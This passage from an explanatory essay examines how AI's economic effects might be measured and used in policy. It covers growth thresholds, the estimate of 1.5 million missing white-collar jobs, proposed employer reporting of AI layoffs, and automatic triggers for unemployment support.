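| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. If it grew by 10% a year, it would double about every seven years, and at 30% it would be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

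Annual growth of either 10% or 30% could be considered comparable to the industrial revolution, depending on what one compares. Britain's economy rarely grew by more than 2% or 3% a year during its industrial revolution, so 10% would be far faster. But economic historians estimate that world output grew by only about 0.3% a year in the three centuries before 1820. Growth later rose tenfold to 3%, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. A law that referred to "a transition comparable to the industrial revolution" would have to specify which comparison to use.

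Economies can grow fast without AI. China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had. Ireland at first reported growth of 26% for 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets there on paper. A threshold based on world output would avoid most such cases, but it would depend on nearly 200 statistical offices, some of which publish late or unreliable figures.

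Even good economic figures arrive slowly. American statisticians publish their first estimate of output about a month after each quarter ends, then revise it for years. A strong quarter or even a strong year can also be a recovery from a recession. Suppose annual growth jumped from 3% to 10% at the start of 2030, and officials waited for two full years of data before accepting that the trend had changed. By early 2032, the economy would already be 14% larger than on its old path.

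Output statistics can also miss a change because they start from what people pay. Suppose lawyers draft a million simple contracts a year at $500 each, or $500 million in total. An AI service then offers contracts of the same quality for $5, and people order ten million a year. They get ten times as many contracts but spend only $50 million. Statisticians can correct for falling prices, but only if they know that the $5 contract is as good as the $500 one. If they treat it as a new product, the industry seems to have shrunk by 90%. A contract that someone drafts at home with a free chatbot hardly appears in the statistics.

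The early costs of a new technology add to the problem. A company that spends a year reorganising its work around AI may produce less during that year, and its accounts won't show the reorganisation as an investment. Economists call the resulting dip and later rise in measured productivity a "J-curve".

The Canadian bank RBC thinks it is too early to declare a structural break due to AI. It notes that American labour productivity recently grew at an annualised rate of 0.8%, compared with more than 3% a year when computers and the internet spread. RBC's judgement about the economy is fair, but low productivity growth is only weak evidence about what AI can do.

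### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

Jobs matter more directly to most people than output does, and governments count them every month. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its earlier growth.

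*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) extends the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

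The size of such a gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If factors unrelated to AI slowed white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, they would account for the entire gap. The researchers mention two such factors, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing of the decline fits these factors at least as well as it fits AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, about a year before the decline. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old, and few employers had reorganised any work around it.

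A general slowdown can't be the whole explanation, because the rest of the economy kept hiring. The report also found that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. This is better evidence than the 1.5 million figure, since it compares industries that use more AI with those that use less. But the industries that use AI most include software and finance, which are also sensitive to interest rates and hired heavily in 2021.

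A stronger method is to compare workers at the same company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this with American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each company as a whole. Higher interest rates can't easily explain this pattern, although they might if companies respond to them by cancelling the projects on which they train junior staff.

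The researchers are cautious about causes, but their report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is more confident. RAISE US, which was founded to help workers adapt to AI, has more than $500 million to spend, and its partners include Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. It's hard to say how these interests might bias the findings. A training organisation has a reason to find displaced workers, while AI developers might prefer not to be blamed for displacing them.

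### Asking employers which jobs AI replaced

Some lawmakers want better evidence from employers. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results.

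The count of unfilled vacancies is the most valuable part, because the missing workers seem to be people nobody hired. It's also the hardest to produce, because a company knows whom it laid off but may never have advertised the junior posts it would have created without AI.

Another weakness of self-reporting is that managers decide what counts as the cause of a layoff. If a bank closes a branch office, moves some of the work abroad and gives the rest to software, it can truthfully give several reasons for the layoffs. A company may also credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway because it wants to impress investors, or blame the economy because it fears bad publicity. In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to the form that employers must file before mass layoffs, and no employer answered yes in the first few months.

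A bill like this would still be useful as an indicator. If thousands of companies report in the same way each quarter, a sudden increase is informative even if the reported numbers are inaccurate. But employers should not owe money based on what they report, or they will quickly start reporting zero.

### Support that starts automatically

Governments often respond to job losses months too late because legislators have to agree on a package first. An automatic trigger avoids this delay. The United States has had one since 1970, which gives unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes a set level. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households whenever the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. This rule had an excellent record until the summer of 2024,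 when it falsely signalled a recession, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work.

AI companies have suggested similar arrangements for their own technology. In October 2025, Anthropic published policy ideas grouped by how severe the disruption might become. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) went further, proposing that extra unemployment benefits and other temporary help start when measures of AI displacement pass preset levels and phase out when conditions improve.

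The choice of measure matters a great deal. For example, a hypothetical country has had a steady 10 million office jobs for a year. Its parliament decides to pay laid-off office workers an extra $400 a week for 26 weeks if the three-month average of office employment falls more than 2% below its level a year earlier.

From January, employers replace 40,000 office workers a month with AI. The average for May to July is 240,000 below the previous year's level, a fall of 2.4%, so support starts when the July figures come out in August. By then 280,000 jobs have gone. The trigger acts late, but probably sooner than parliament would have.

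Now suppose employment falls by the same amount because of high interest rates rather than AI. Support starts on the same day, and if 200,000 people claim it, the false alarm costs about $2.1 billion. That isn't all waste, since a bank clerk who loses a job to high interest rates has the same rent to pay as one who loses it to software. The mistake would be more serious if the trigger also started a tax on AI companies, or a programme to retrain people for new careers when their old jobs were about to return.

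In a third version, the country used to add 200,000 office jobs a year, mostly for graduates. AI takes over the junior work, so employers stop creating these jobs but keep their existing staff. After three years the country has 600,000 fewer jobs than it would have had on its old path, but support has never started because employment hasn't fallen. Real American figures look similar. White-collar employment fell by 700,000 jobs, or about 2%, but this took more than three years, so a trigger that required a 2% fall within one year would probably have missed it.

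Parliament could instead measure employment against its old trend, and support would then start early in the second year. But this would write the disputed trend into law, and a slightly different starting year could decide whether the government pays out billions of dollars. The measure could also count job losses before gains because, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, standard data can struggle to capture the jobs that new technologies create.

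The form of support also has to suit the people affected. Most graduates who have never had a job don't qualify for unemployment benefits, so even a trigger that worked perfectly would do little for them. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs that graduates could apply for, in areas such as caregiving and education.

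Some researchers prefer not to wait for a trigger. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of the disruption is no excuse for failing to help workers today. This argument is most persuasive for measures that would be useful anyway, such as making benefits easier to claim. The case for waiting for a trigger is stronger for an expensive programme designed specifically for mass automation.

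### Waiting for the effects

Governing by impact is attractive mainly because it measures what people care about. Losing an income harms a family even if the software responsible scores badly on long-term memory. Impact measures also avoid most of the problems with capability tests. Nobody has to choose a test harness or decide how many domains count as "most", and a developer can't improve the unemployment rate by training its model differently, as it can with a test score.

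However, if office jobs fall by 3%, the total doesn't show which of a dozen developers, or of the millions of companies that use their models, should have acted. Economic thresholds are therefore a poor way to impose duties on companies, but they suit government duties such as paying benefits.

Measures of profit, growth and jobs also give no warning of sudden harms. A model that helps someone release a dangerous virus might have no measurable effect on output or employment until it causes a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to follow several leading indicators in real time. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Some economic harm is also hard to reverse. Studies have found that people who graduated in recessions earned less for about ten years, so a government that waits three years for convincing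 data will act too late for several classes of graduates.

A third kind of measure, between laboratory tests and economic effects, is whether AI could do people's work well, regardless of whether employers use it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for one such milestone, machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047.

AI that outperforms people at every kind of work sounds a long way off, probably in part because of the word "every". The milestone would be postponed if people stayed ahead at a single kind of work, perhaps diplomacy or psychotherapy. The labour market could change enormously before then. Jobs can also be lost before AI outperforms anyone, because employers can replace a worker with a system that is adequate and much cheaper.

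Forecasts of economic effects are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers brought forward their median date for this milestone by 13 years, and for the full automation of labour by 48 years.

A labour ministry could publish a running count of the occupations in which AI already does the work as well as a good professional, along with the number of people who work in them. This would be more useful to officials than a single distant milestone, such as AI outperforming people at every task. If the count included bookkeeping and translation this year and contract law was added next year, the ministry could warn students and prepare support before job losses appeared in the statistics.
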